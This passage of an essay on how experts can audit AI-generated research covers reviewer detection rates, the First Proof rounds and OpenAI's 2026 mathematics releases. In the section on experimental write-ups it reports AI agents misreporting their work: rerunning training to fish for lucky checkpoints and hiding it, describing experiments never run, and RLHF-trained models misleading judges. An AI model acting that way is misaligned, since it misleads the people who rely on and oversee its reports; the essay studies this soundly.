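Independence here means that when one reviewer misses an error, the next is no more likely to miss it. This is rarely true, because some errors are harder to see than others, as the BMJ trial showed. Kim, Deng and colleagues mention a more extreme case from an experiment at a major machine-learning conference, in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. At a detection rate of 0.29, about 23 would have identified it. If each reviewer's true chance of finding that flaw was 1 in 79, three reviewers together would find it less than 4% of the time.

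Suppose that in the invented subfield, no specialist would notice 40% of the serious errors, perhaps because they all learned the same methods from the same few people. To keep the average detection rate at 0.29, each reviewer must find each of the remaining errors with probability 0.29 / 0.6 = 0.48. Three reviewers then find 0.6 × (1 − 0.52³) = 0.52 of all the serious errors, instead of 0.64, and adding more reviewers can't raise that above 0.60. The shortfall arises because some errors are harder to find than others, and differences in skill between reviewers don't contribute to it if the organisers choose reviewers at random.

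Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly faults 10% of sound papers, independently of the others, three together will wrongly fault 27%. In the next table, as before, 20 of every 100 papers are assumed to have one serious error, and a paper passes only if no reviewer faults it.

| Reviewers | Errors found, independent | Errors found, shared blind spots | Chance of a serious error after a pass, independent | Chance of a serious error after a pass, shared blind spots |
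| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| 3 | 64% | 52% | 10.9% | 14.2% |
| 5 | 82% | 58% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| 8 | 94% | 60% | 3.6% | 19.0% |

A pass from eight reviewers is good evidence that a paper is sound if they judge independently, but weaker evidence than a pass from one if they share blind spots. In that case, adding reviewers beyond the third leads the group to fault more sound papers but find hardly any more errors, so papers with hidden errors make up a growing share of those that pass.

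Following up every objection would prevent this. If the authors could clear all the sound papers, the chance of a serious error after eight reviewers would be about 9%. More reviewers would barely lower that chance, because almost all the remaining errors are ones nobody in the subfield can see.

The 40% is a guess. To measure it, researchers would have to show the same planted errors to many reviewers and publish a detection rate for each error as well as the average.

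### What discussion does

Reviewers often talk before a decision, and they agree much more afterwards. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) had 42 experienced NIH reviewers, in four panels, score the same pool of applications. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa. Within panels, alpha rose from an average of 0.09 before discussion to 0.67 in the final scores. Between panels, it fell from 0.23 to −0.05. Only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel, so the fall is uncertain, but the study found no sign that discussion brought the panels closer together.

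In one of the recorded meetings, three reviewers each gave an application a 4, on a scale where 1 is best. The chair remarked that they had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very good score. One reviewer changed to a 5, and the other two immediately did the same. Nobody had said anything new about the application, and a panel with a different chair might have kept the 4s.

Other comparisons of separate groups also found little or no benefit from discussion. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish trial by Fogelholm and colleagues, which randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels for the same 65 applications and found that discussion did not improve reliability. At NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after.

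The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that reviewers judge independently, so it shouldn't be applied to scores given after reviewers have read one another's comments. At ICLR 2025, two reviews of the same paper correlated at 0.15 before rebuttal and discussion and at 0.33 afterwards. The formula would turn this into a rise from 0.35 to 0.60 in the reliability of three reviewers' average score. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the same kind of score changes without adding any information about the papers. Agreement rose, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real rebuttals can contain new information, so the true effect may have been better.

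Discussion might help reviewers judge correctness more than merit. A reviewer who has found a gap in a proof can show it to the others to check, but nobody can prove that a paper deserves a particular score. The studies above measured scores, so they don't test this. Organisers can reduce the risk of reviewers simply going along with the others by having each one submit a written list of errors before seeing anyone else's.

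### Reviewers who look for different things

In an adversarial pair, one reviewer tries to show that the paper is wrong and the other defends it. There is little direct evidence on how well this works, but studies of single reviewers suggest that the attacker would find more errors than usual. Orthopaedic reviewers found more errors in a paper when its result was disappointing, and some of the BMJ's reviewers looked harder once they realised that someone had corrupted the papers. The defender would help identify false alarms. But assigning these roles would not help the pair find an error that neither has the background to notice.

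Reviewers with different expertise could find some of those errors. Suppose two reviewers each find 29% of the serious errors. Together they find 44% if they share the 40% blind spot, and 50% if they are independent. If they never find the same error, they find 58%, which is more than three reviewers with the shared blind spot would find.

That last pair of reviewers would score very poorly in a study of reliability because they never report the same error. Bornmann and colleagues quote a similar view from the researcher John Bailar, who thought too much agreement meant some reviewers were redundant.

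Pairs of reviewers who notice different errors may be hard to find. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Most of the associations it found between agreement and factors including the reviewers' similarity, experience and specialism were small. Organisers may therefore not be able to tell from two CVs whether the reviewers will notice different errors, but they could test this directly by giving candidates the same set of planted errors.

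## How experts fare when the research was written by AI

Reviewers learn what bad work looks like from papers written by people, and the detection rates from medical journals also come from such papers. Flawed AI-generated research can look quite different.

### Cues that have lost their value

The mathematics referees Greiffenhagen studied concentrated on whatever seemed suspicious, and what seems suspicious depends on what a referee is used to. A person who writes fluently in a subfield's notation has usually worked in it for years, and one who has written out thirty pages of calculation has usually had time to notice if the idea behind them doesn't work. A language model can produce both the notation and the thirty pages whether or not the argument is good.

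An author's record was never a perfect guide to whether a paper is correct. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts that the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky found a false lemma at the heart of an important paper he had published years earlier. The mistake had survived because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. AI-generated papers often have no human author whose record reviewers could consider.

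Reviewers also judge whether a result is plausible. Fukui, a psychiatrist with no training as a mathematician, submitted a long proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. Claimed proofs of this problem nearly always contain a mistake, so the reviewer suggested that Fukui write the proof in Lean rather than checking it for one. Fukui did this with the help of AI agents and discovered a necessary step that he had never proved. The reviewer had been right to doubt the proof without finding the error. But a reviewer who reasoned the same way would have dismissed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge wrote with Anthropic's model Claude and released in November 2026.

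Training may weaken these cues further. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models to win human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge each of the models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for the reading questions and 18% for the programming problems. This fits Bowkis and colleagues' argument that training on approval keeps the errors people miss. However, the models are now old and the judges had little time, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a specialist with twenty hours would do.

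### Three rounds of First Proof

First Proof, the challenge that OpenAI entered in February 2026, gives better evidence because specialists checked the proofs. Its organisers, a group of mathematicians, had solved the ten problems but not published the solutions. OpenAI's researchers used ChatGPT to help verify the proofs, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. They thought the proof for the second problem was likely to be correct, but within six days of releasing the proofs, OpenAI had changed its mind because of the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

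The people who corrected OpenAI could compare its attempts with published solutions. In *First Proof Solutions and Comments*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) had published their own solutions and included notes on AI attempts, to help specialists judge such answers. Scientific American describes people eagerly analysing the attempts on online discussion boards. Someone auditing a proof of an open problem has no correct solution to compare it with.

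In the second round, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists as referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, report the verdicts on 39 proofs from four systems. Two or three referees read each proof without knowing which system had written it, and the editors combined their reports into one verdict:

| Verdict | Proofs |
| --- | --- |
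| Essentially flawless | 5 |
| Minor revisions | 12 |
| Major revisions | 3 |
| Reject | 19 |

Counting minor revisions as a pass, 17 proofs passed and 22 failed. Seven of the ten problems had at least one proof that passed.

The reports show that the usual signs of care had become misleading. Referees repeatedly found that the systems worked out routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". One rejected proof was easy to read but lacked its most important step. For another problem, one reviewer considered a correct proof the worst written of the four.

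References were no more reliable. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro "proved" a geometry statement by quoting a theorem that was essentially the same statement. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had contributed the problem. The paper exists, but the theorem isn't in it. An outsider checking the reference list would have found a real paper by a suitable author on a related subject. On a different problem, two systems gave correct proofs that closely followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, down to its labels, without citing it.

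Some errors required a specialist to find. In a proof about random processes, ChatGPT used a cited result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only *almost* everywhere, which allows exceptions with probability zero. Those exceptions were the whole difficulty of the problem. All three referees recommended rejection, but the editors thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

The referees seem to have agreed about correctness much more than reviewers usually agree about merit. The published summaries describe no proof that one referee would have passed and another failed, though smaller disagreements were common. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reused the referees' reports to build a benchmark for automatic checkers. The benchmark excludes one error-ridden system and every proof on which the referees disagreed, leaving only 16 of about 29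 proofs. The referees also worked in the same place and could ask one another to clarify points of mathematics, so their judgements weren't entirely independent.

These results don't give a detection rate, because the reports would not show an error that every referee missed. The conditions were also unusually good. Each proof was at most 12 pages long. The organisers paid the graders, who met for two days of intensive reviewing (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). Even so, Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task".

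The third round, in October 2026, tested five systems on ten new problems. Its roughly 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). An incorrect answer could score below zero, while a blank one scored zero. As *From Solvers to Research* (2026) observes, this makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the number correct for each system:

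| System | Correct out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil, an academic system that calls several models | 9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 |
| MerLean, an academic system | 4 |
| Anthropic's Siege, which declined to answer five | 3 |
| Humanize, built on an open-weight model | 0 |

Correct proofs were often poorly written. First Proof (2026) reports that nine of ProofCouncil's ten answers were correct, but a third had negative average scores for exposition. A referee who distrusted clumsy proofs would have doubted several correct ones.

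Knowing which system wrote a proof was a much better guide to whether it was correct. The odds of a wrong answer were 3 to 7 for GPT-6 Astra alone and 1 to 9 for ProofCouncil, which relies mainly on the same model. These odds differ by a factor of nearly four, while a flag from a reviewer in the invented subfield multiplies the odds of an error by only 2.9. Ten problems are too few to estimate the factor precisely, and a system that does well on short proofs may do badly on other work. But a system's tested error rate could partly replace the author's reputation, provided the people releasing a paper disclose exactly how they produced it.

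### What a write-up leaves out

A referee can in principle check a proof by reading it. Experimental papers are harder to check because the referee has to trust the description of what the researchers did.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI had two models try to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method didn't help, and Sol's achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training.

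Both write-ups made the research look better than it was. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by luck more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also explained at length how the methods worked, although those mechanisms contributed little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work that the methods drew on.

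If a useless method's scores are normally distributed around the baseline's score, the best of ten runs will beat the baseline by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. A reader who sees only that best score can recompute every number in the paper without finding a mistake. Epoch's researchers could see what the write-ups omitted because they had transcripts of the models' work.

The problem extends beyond machine learning. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories each proposed an unpublished follow-up to a paper and listed the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each, in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. Most often, a paper described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the record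 of its experiments. Journal referees rarely receive such a record. Auditors of AI-generated experimental research therefore need the code and complete logs, including those of failed runs.

But agents don't always hide their failures. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model and further credit for experiments. The agents did the engineering without help and openly reported their disappointing results. Kirgis and colleagues checked the logs and code and found no sign of hidden or misrepresented experiments.

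Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. They rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. One reviewer found that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few that failed. The other couldn't see why the agent had chosen its experiments, and complained that heavy hedging often hid what it had done and found.

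These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so few auditors will be better qualified. But the papers were poor enough that it was easy to find fault with them. A harder test would be a polished paper with one false assumption, like the safety assessments that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

### AI papers in blind review

The reviewers in that study knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Either fact could have made them harsher. Some AI-generated papers have done better with reviewers who didn't know an AI had written them.

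Kirgis and colleagues summarise two cases from 2025. The developers of AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana, submitted three of its manuscripts for double-blind review at a workshop of the ICLR conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for research on language processing. People had helped prepare that manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees.

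These acceptances show that AI-generated papers can satisfy ordinary reviewers, but not how often, because a developer can submit many cheaply generated papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). AI Scientist-v2's one-in-three acceptance rate includes the failures, but it is based on only three short papers submitted to a workshop.

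Acceptance is also weak evidence that a paper is correct. NeurIPS, for example, tells reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but doesn't ask them to verify every line. The AI papers may have passed because they were sound, or because their errors were hard to notice. To separate these explanations, researchers could plant the same errors in matched human-written and AI-written papers, hide who wrote each one, and compare how often reviewers catch the errors. First Proof hid only which AI system had written a proof, and neither of the 2025 cases included a matched set of human papers.

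### When the expert is wrong

As AI systems improve, more of the objections to their work will be mistaken. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a leading expert about a day or less. The specialists supplied the correct answers, mostly by adapting calculations from their own recent papers, and the researchers graded five AI agents against those answers.

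GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have made several errors. When the researchers consulted the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in the specialists' own solutions, even though the specialists had chosen the problems themselves from their own areas. Astra's answer matched the corrected one in each of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

The researchers found the errors because Astra disagreed with the answer key. If Astra and a specialist had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to recheck the answer. So the corrected key may still contain errors, which would tend to be ones that people and AI systems share.

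What an objection is worth depends on how often the work is wrong. The next table applies the reviewer from the invented subfield, with a detection rate of 0.29 and a false alarm rate of 0.10, to work with different error rates:

| Example of the error rate | Share of work that is wrong | Wrong among flagged work | Wrong among passed work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra in TheoPhysEval | 2% | 6% | 1.6% |
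| ProofCouncil in First Proof's third round | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| The invented subfield | 20% | 42% | 16.5% |
| All systems in First Proof's second round | 56% | 79% | 51% |

The specialists in these tests probably had higher detection rates than this reviewer, and a wrong final answer in physics isn't the same as a flawed paper. But if a system is right 98% of the time, 94% of this reviewer's objections would be false alarms. They might still be worth following up, since one real error can matter a great deal.

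### Ten results from August 2026

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to, or major advances on, ten problems that had gone at least a decade without progress on the main result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that an internal model found the arguments, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then formalised them in Lean. These results have had more public scrutiny than most AI-generated research.

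Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments covering all ten chapters of OpenAI's manuscript and found no surviving confirmed error in any main result. For comparison, OpenAI withdrew three proofs from its much larger October release within four days and repaired 14 others, by Leech and colleagues' count.

One assessment wrongly reported a serious mistake in the chapter on quantum games because the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol. With the bar, a condition in the proof concerned the probability of *not* winning. Without it, the reviewer saw a condition about winning. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, which had a counterexample, but that formula wasn't in the proof. The reviewers withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. Anyone who audits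 from extracted text, or gives it to an AI assistant, can misread a formula in the same way.

Chapter 8, on Ehrhart's conjecture about the largest possible volume of certain convex shapes, remains only partly verified. Neither of its two reviewers confirmed an error, but one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because several analytic steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki sensibly refuse to average the two recommendations, since the second reviewer neither found the proof wrong nor could establish that it was right.

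The clean record is weaker evidence than the number of assessments suggests. Sienicki and Sienicki organised the project, contributed to it, raised the mistaken objection, and used AI to help write their article. They acknowledge that 18 documents don't represent 18 independent reviewers. Some assessments covered only part of a proof. In one, the reviewer recalculated an important constant in the chapter on sphere packing but didn't rederive all the estimates. Three of the ten chapters have only one assessment each. The reports also can't show how many errors specialists miss when they read proofs.

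Later research supports some of the results more strongly. Two papers adapted the method of Chapter 3 to construct new examples of non-sofic groups, a kind of infinite group whose existence had been a central open question. The researchers had to understand how the construction worked, but they didn't check every line of OpenAI's proof. For Chapter 4, the mathematician Zhou independently found a counterexample to the same conjecture with AI assistance, but didn't reproduce OpenAI's stronger claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

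Chapter 7, on the difficulty of finding the lattice point closest to a given target, has the most direct confirmation. OpenAI's theorem rules out efficient approximation within a factor of *n*^(1/400), under standard assumptions about which problems are hard. A later paper by Song raised the factor to nearly *n*^(1/8). If the two papers use matching definitions and assumptions, Song's theorem implies OpenAI's, so the result would stand even if OpenAI's proof contained a mistake.

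## How long checking takes, and what happens when output outruns it

OpenAI's ten August results attracted 18 assessments. Two months later the company released results on 372 problems, and covering those equally well would take about 670. Whether a field can supply that much checking depends on how many people it has, how much time they give, how long a read takes and how many readers each paper gets:

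papers checked per month = (people × hours each) / (hours per read × readers per paper)

In the invented subfield, AI systems write 100 papers a month, and the 60 specialists have 480 hours a month to check them. At 20 hours per reader for each paper, that is enough for 480 / 20 = 24 papers with one reader each or 480 / 60 = 8 papers with three.

### How long a read takes

Ordinary referees spend much less than twenty hours on a review. The median was five hours, according to *Global State of Peer Review* (2018) by Publons, a company that kept records of reviewers' work. Spending longer may not produce a better review. In *What Makes a Good Reviewer and a Good Review for a General Medical Journal?* (1998), Black, van Rooyen and colleagues found that reviews for the BMJ improved with up to three hours of work, but not beyond. However, they graded the reviews on a general quality scale and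 didn't count errors, and papers in medical journals are usually short.

The second round of First Proof allows a rough estimate of checking time in mathematics. Its 30 referees had two days to give each of the 39 proofs two or three reads. If they worked eight hours a day, they had 480 hours in total, or between four and six hours a read. Those proofs had at most 12 pages, and the problems already had solutions. One of OpenAI's October papers has 199 pages, and a single read at the same pace would take more than 80 hours.

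The estimate of errors caught depends heavily on the reading time per paper. If five hours were enough to find 29% of serious errors, the subfield could read 96 of its 100 papers a month and catch 5.6 flawed ones. With twenty-hour reads, it catches 1.4. The BMJ's reviewers probably reached 29% in a few hours, but they were reading simple trials with several errors each. Nobody has measured how detection on frontier papers changes with reading time. An experiment could do so cheaply by giving specialists the same flawed paper for five, ten or twenty hours.

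### The load on journals and conferences

Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated that reviewers worldwide spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020. If a careful read takes twenty hours, that is enough time for about five million. Elsevier and Springer Nature alone received about 7.3 million submissions in 2025, and giving each one a single careful read would have taken more hours than the 2020 estimate. Journals cope because a normal review is much shorter, and because editors reject many papers without sending them out for review.

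The large machine-learning conferences have many reviewers, but the reviewers are busy. NeurIPS had about one reviewer for each of its 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025. If each paper got four reviews of five hours, reviewing took about 430,000 hours, or 21 per reviewer. That would also have been enough time for one twenty-hour read of every paper. At ICLR, the number of reviewed papers grew by about 70% a year between 2023 and 2027. Four five-hour reviews of each 2027 paper would take about 810,000 hours, a year's work for about 420 full-time researchers.

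Conferences have kept up with this growth partly by requiring authors to review, so the number of people in the formula rises with the number of papers. Papers written by an AI system without human authors add no reviewers. If output in the invented subfield grew by 70% a year and the number of specialists by 5%, the specialists could read 24% of the papers in the first year and less than 6% three years later.

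### Many papers once, or a few papers well

The subfield's specialists can spread their 24 reads thinly or concentrate them. Suppose they choose papers at random and that three readers of the same paper judge independently:

| | One reader per paper | Three readers per paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers read | 24 | 8 |
| Flawed papers among them | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Flawed papers caught | 1.4 | 1.0 |
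| Papers that pass | 20.7 | 5.2 |
| Chance of a serious error after a pass | 16.5% | 10.9% |
| Papers nobody reads | 76 | 92 |

While some papers are still unread, having a specialist read each paper once catches more errors than having three specialists read fewer papers, because the first reader is the most likely to find something new. The chance is 0.20 × 0.29 = 5.8% for the first reader, 4.1% for the second and 2.9% for the third. If the readers share blind spots, the advantage of single reads is larger, since three readers per paper would catch only 0.8 flawed papers a month. Someone about to build on one particular paper would still rather have three people read it, because errors caught in other papers don't help them.

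Either way, at least 18 of the 20 flawed papers go out uncaught every month. With single reads, the backlog would reach 912 papers after a year, and the 60 specialists would need more than three years to read them even if the AI systems wrote no more papers.

Random samples are more useful for judging the system that wrote the papers than for judging the papers. Suppose the specialists read 24 random papers a month and follow up every objection, so that no false alarms remain. In a year they read 288 papers and find serious errors in about 17, or 5.8%. Dividing by the detection rate of 0.29 gives an error rate of 20%. The standard error is

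√(0.058 × 0.942 / 288) / 0.29 ≈ 0.05

or about five percentage points. After a single month it would be 16 points, too large to distinguish a good system from a bad one. The method also requires a detection rate that someone has measured with planted errors. If the true rate were 0.20, the same 17 finds would mean that 29% of the papers were flawed.

### Reading the important papers first

Papers don't matter equally, and the choice between one reader and three looks different when that is taken into account. Suppose ten of the 100 papers each matter nine times as much as any of the others, perhaps because later work depends on them. These ten then account for half of the total importance. The next table weights each error by the importance of the paper it is in, and again treats readers as independent:

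| How the specialists spend 24 reads | Share of weighted errors caught |
| --- | --- |
| 24 random papers, one reader each | 7% |
| The 10 important papers and 14 others, one reader each | 17% |
| 8 of the important papers, three readers each | 26% |
| The 10 important papers, two readers each, and a third for 4 of them | 28% |

Ranking the papers leaves 90 of them unread, but it quadruples the value of the same 480 hours. It also makes extra readers worthwhile, because a third read of an important paper is then worth more than a first read of a minor one.

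Ranking works only if someone can tell quickly which papers are important. Mathematics editors do this by asking senior experts for quick opinions. According to the blog post *Could A.I. be good for scientists but bad for science?* (2026), the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth worry that AI reduces the effort of writing polished, correct papers faster than the effort of judging whether they matter. Even a one-hour look at each of the 100 papers would use 100 of the specialists' hours and leave time for 19 careful reads. If the aim were to catch as many errors as possible, that first look would be worthwhile only if it raised the share of flawed papers among those read carefully from 20% to more than 25%.

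### The October 2026 release

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and, on 6 October 2026, published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. According to Leech and colleagues, the company claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof.

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues put the cost of that very roughly at $100 to $1,000. At 20 hours per manuscript and about two manuscripts per problem, a specialist would need about 40 hours to read each result carefully once, some thirteen times as long as the model's three. Reading all 722 manuscripts would take 14,440 hours, or about seven and a half years of one person's working time. That isn't much for mathematics as a whole,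 but the manuscripts cover many areas, and only the specialists in each area can read its share.

OpenAI had consulted an advisory group on AI at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to release the results. It put the manuscripts in a public GitHub repository, with a procedure for revising them. It included prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

The first errors came to light within a day of release. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October the company had repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

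Seventeen corrections in 722 manuscripts is 2.4%, but this counts only errors found in four days, and few people can have read any of the longer papers by then. If one reader with a detection rate of 0.29 had read every manuscript, 17 corrections would suggest about 59 flawed manuscripts. The true number could be higher because many manuscripts had no reader, or lower because some of the corrections may have been small.

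The withdrawals also show why the order of checking matters. One of the results, if correct, settles a famous question by proving that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers had an independent 20% chance of a serious error, the chance that all three were sound would be 0.8³, or 51%. A specialist with time to check only one should probably choose a paper that the others use.

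### Who has checked the results since

By early December nobody seemed to have published a count of how many of the 372 results anyone outside OpenAI had read in full. Information about checking is available only for particular papers, and the most famous paper is also the best checked. It runs to 199 pages and proves a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Nobody had been able to exclude zeros from any strip of fixed width beside that line. The model's proof excludes zeros with real part above 7/8, for both the zeta function and the related Dirichlet *L*-functions.

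This result has a Lean proof, and an outside GitHub user has replicated the check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a mismatch with the original claim. Stronger confirmation came in November with Alpöge's proof with Claude, which covers the full Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet *L*-functions, as Fukui recounts. That proof implies OpenAI's theorem, so the October result is true even if no one reads its 199 pages.

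Checking a result that has no Lean proof depends on a specialist taking an interest, and the writing can put specialists off. Melissa Lee, in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems on the list and tried to read the solution. He told her that as a journal editor he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". He was qualified and interested, but he still didn't reach a verdict on whether the solution was correct.

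Some checking is less public. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) write that expert referees are reportedly prescreening selected manuscripts. They object that these referees are hand-picked and know where the papers came from and what verdict their sponsors hope for. That is a fair objection to calling the process peer review, but it matters less for correctness, because the manuscripts are public and anyone who doubts a referee can look for errors. OpenAI has also promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results, which would add paid hours to the formula.

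### Whether the flood is noise

DeMillo and Lipton have been making a related argument since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis wrote that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising, simplifying and using its proof. In their view, a computer's approval can't replace this process, which depends on human attention. DeMillo and Lipton now call the October release "industrial pollution". They argue that proofs take almost no effort to produce with AI, while attention is as limited as ever, so if there are enough manuscripts, readers are certain to fail to separate the good from the bad.

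The invented subfield supports the core of this argument, since with 100 papers arriving and 24 reads available, most papers go unread however the specialists divide their time. But DeMillo and Lipton also insist that mathematicians owe these manuscripts nothing, and an unread file on GitHub uses up no attention, so the harm has to come about in some other way. One possibility, which they credit to Terence Tao, is that an undigested machine solution discourages people from exploring a problem in their own way. A student may not want to spend three years on a question that a computer may already have answered, and can't easily check the answer.

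As a remedy, they propose a challenge to companies that think their AI has solved an important problem. Such a company could choose one theorem and send someone to present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts for short talks. The presenter would defend the definitions and answer questions from the audience. If the result turned out to be flawed, the company's reputation would suffer.

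This would shift much of the work from readers to producers, and it would limit a company to results that at least one of its people understands. It would also rank the results, since no company would send someone to defend a minor one. But it is a weak check on correctness, because an audience at a short talk would be unlikely to spot a sign error deep in a long manuscript. DeMillo and Lipton themselves say that acceptance for a talk doesn't certify a result.

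The mathematician Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who had proved the zeta-function result would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). The number theorist Frank Calegari called it a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without the full Riemann hypothesis. Citing the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Leech and colleagues describe the question about solutions in fractions as arguably among the biggest open problems.

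These reactions are hard to reconcile with DeMillo and Lipton's claim that a proof nobody can read is useless even if it is correct. Many theorems begin "if there is a strip without zeros, then", and the October result makes them unconditional. DeMillo and Lipton reply that mathematicians don't go through the literature deleting such clauses, and that the interesting mathematics was already in the conditional theorem. The ideas were already there, but someone who wants to rely on the conclusion still needs to know that the condition holds.

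They also predict that formal checking will never fully certify a proof of a truly interesting theorem, but the Riemann hypothesis is a counterexample. According to Fukui, dozens of people rebuilt Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean within a day of their release, and the organisations behind Lean and its main library then certified both the statement and the proof. The referees of the Kepler proof had not been able to certify it after about four years.

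Understanding the proof is taking much longer. Alpöge released a four-page note with the code because he had not yet mastered the mathematics around his own argument. Five days later someone had a version about 150 times shorter. A 265-page guide for human readers also appeared, but it reduces the central step to thirteen hypotheses without proving them.

The two sides are closer on the value of understanding than their language suggests. *From Solvers to Research*, which came out before the October release, reports that Timothy Gowers stresses the insight that makes a correct solution intelligible, and that Peter Scholze endorsed a declaration emphasising human understanding and the communal development of ideas. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) favours having agents maintain formal libraries. But it concedes that these libraries will grow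 faster than anyone can read them, and that it is unclear what it means for a community to know a result none of its members has read. In response, it proposes giving papers, summaries and discussions as much support as the library.

An auditor has to establish only that a result is correct, not understand it, which helps when a Lean proof exists. Instead of reading for twenty hours, the auditor only has to confirm that the formal statement is the right one, and so can check more results. DeMillo and Lipton's arithmetic still applies in full to the 58% of October's results that had no complete Lean proof, and to nearly all research outside mathematics.

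### Left to Solve

In late November a French website, Left to Solve, invited people to set their own AI agents to work on the tens of thousands of open problems it lists. Submissions count only if a proof checker accepts them. In one early snapshot of the site, agents belonging to 119 people had submitted 520 proofs since midnight, and the checker had accepted 357. According to the site, most of the proofs accepted by then were of known results, and no open problem had been solved.

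By 1 December, Tom's Guide had spread a much larger total in *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. The next day DeMillo objected on his blog, Number 10, in *A Public Experiment in Industrial-Scale Math Proof Production* (2026), that people still had to decide what thousands of the accepted proofs had established, and that many had already been labelled as answering the wrong question.

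Both descriptions can be accurate, since a proof checker also accepts proofs of misformalised problems. Suppose a specialist needs one hour to decide whether a proof settles the problem it claims to. Checking the 2,600 proofs that volunteers' agents produced in a few days would then take 2,600 hours, which is more than five months of all the time the 60 specialists in the invented subfield can give.

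## How fast new auditors can be trained

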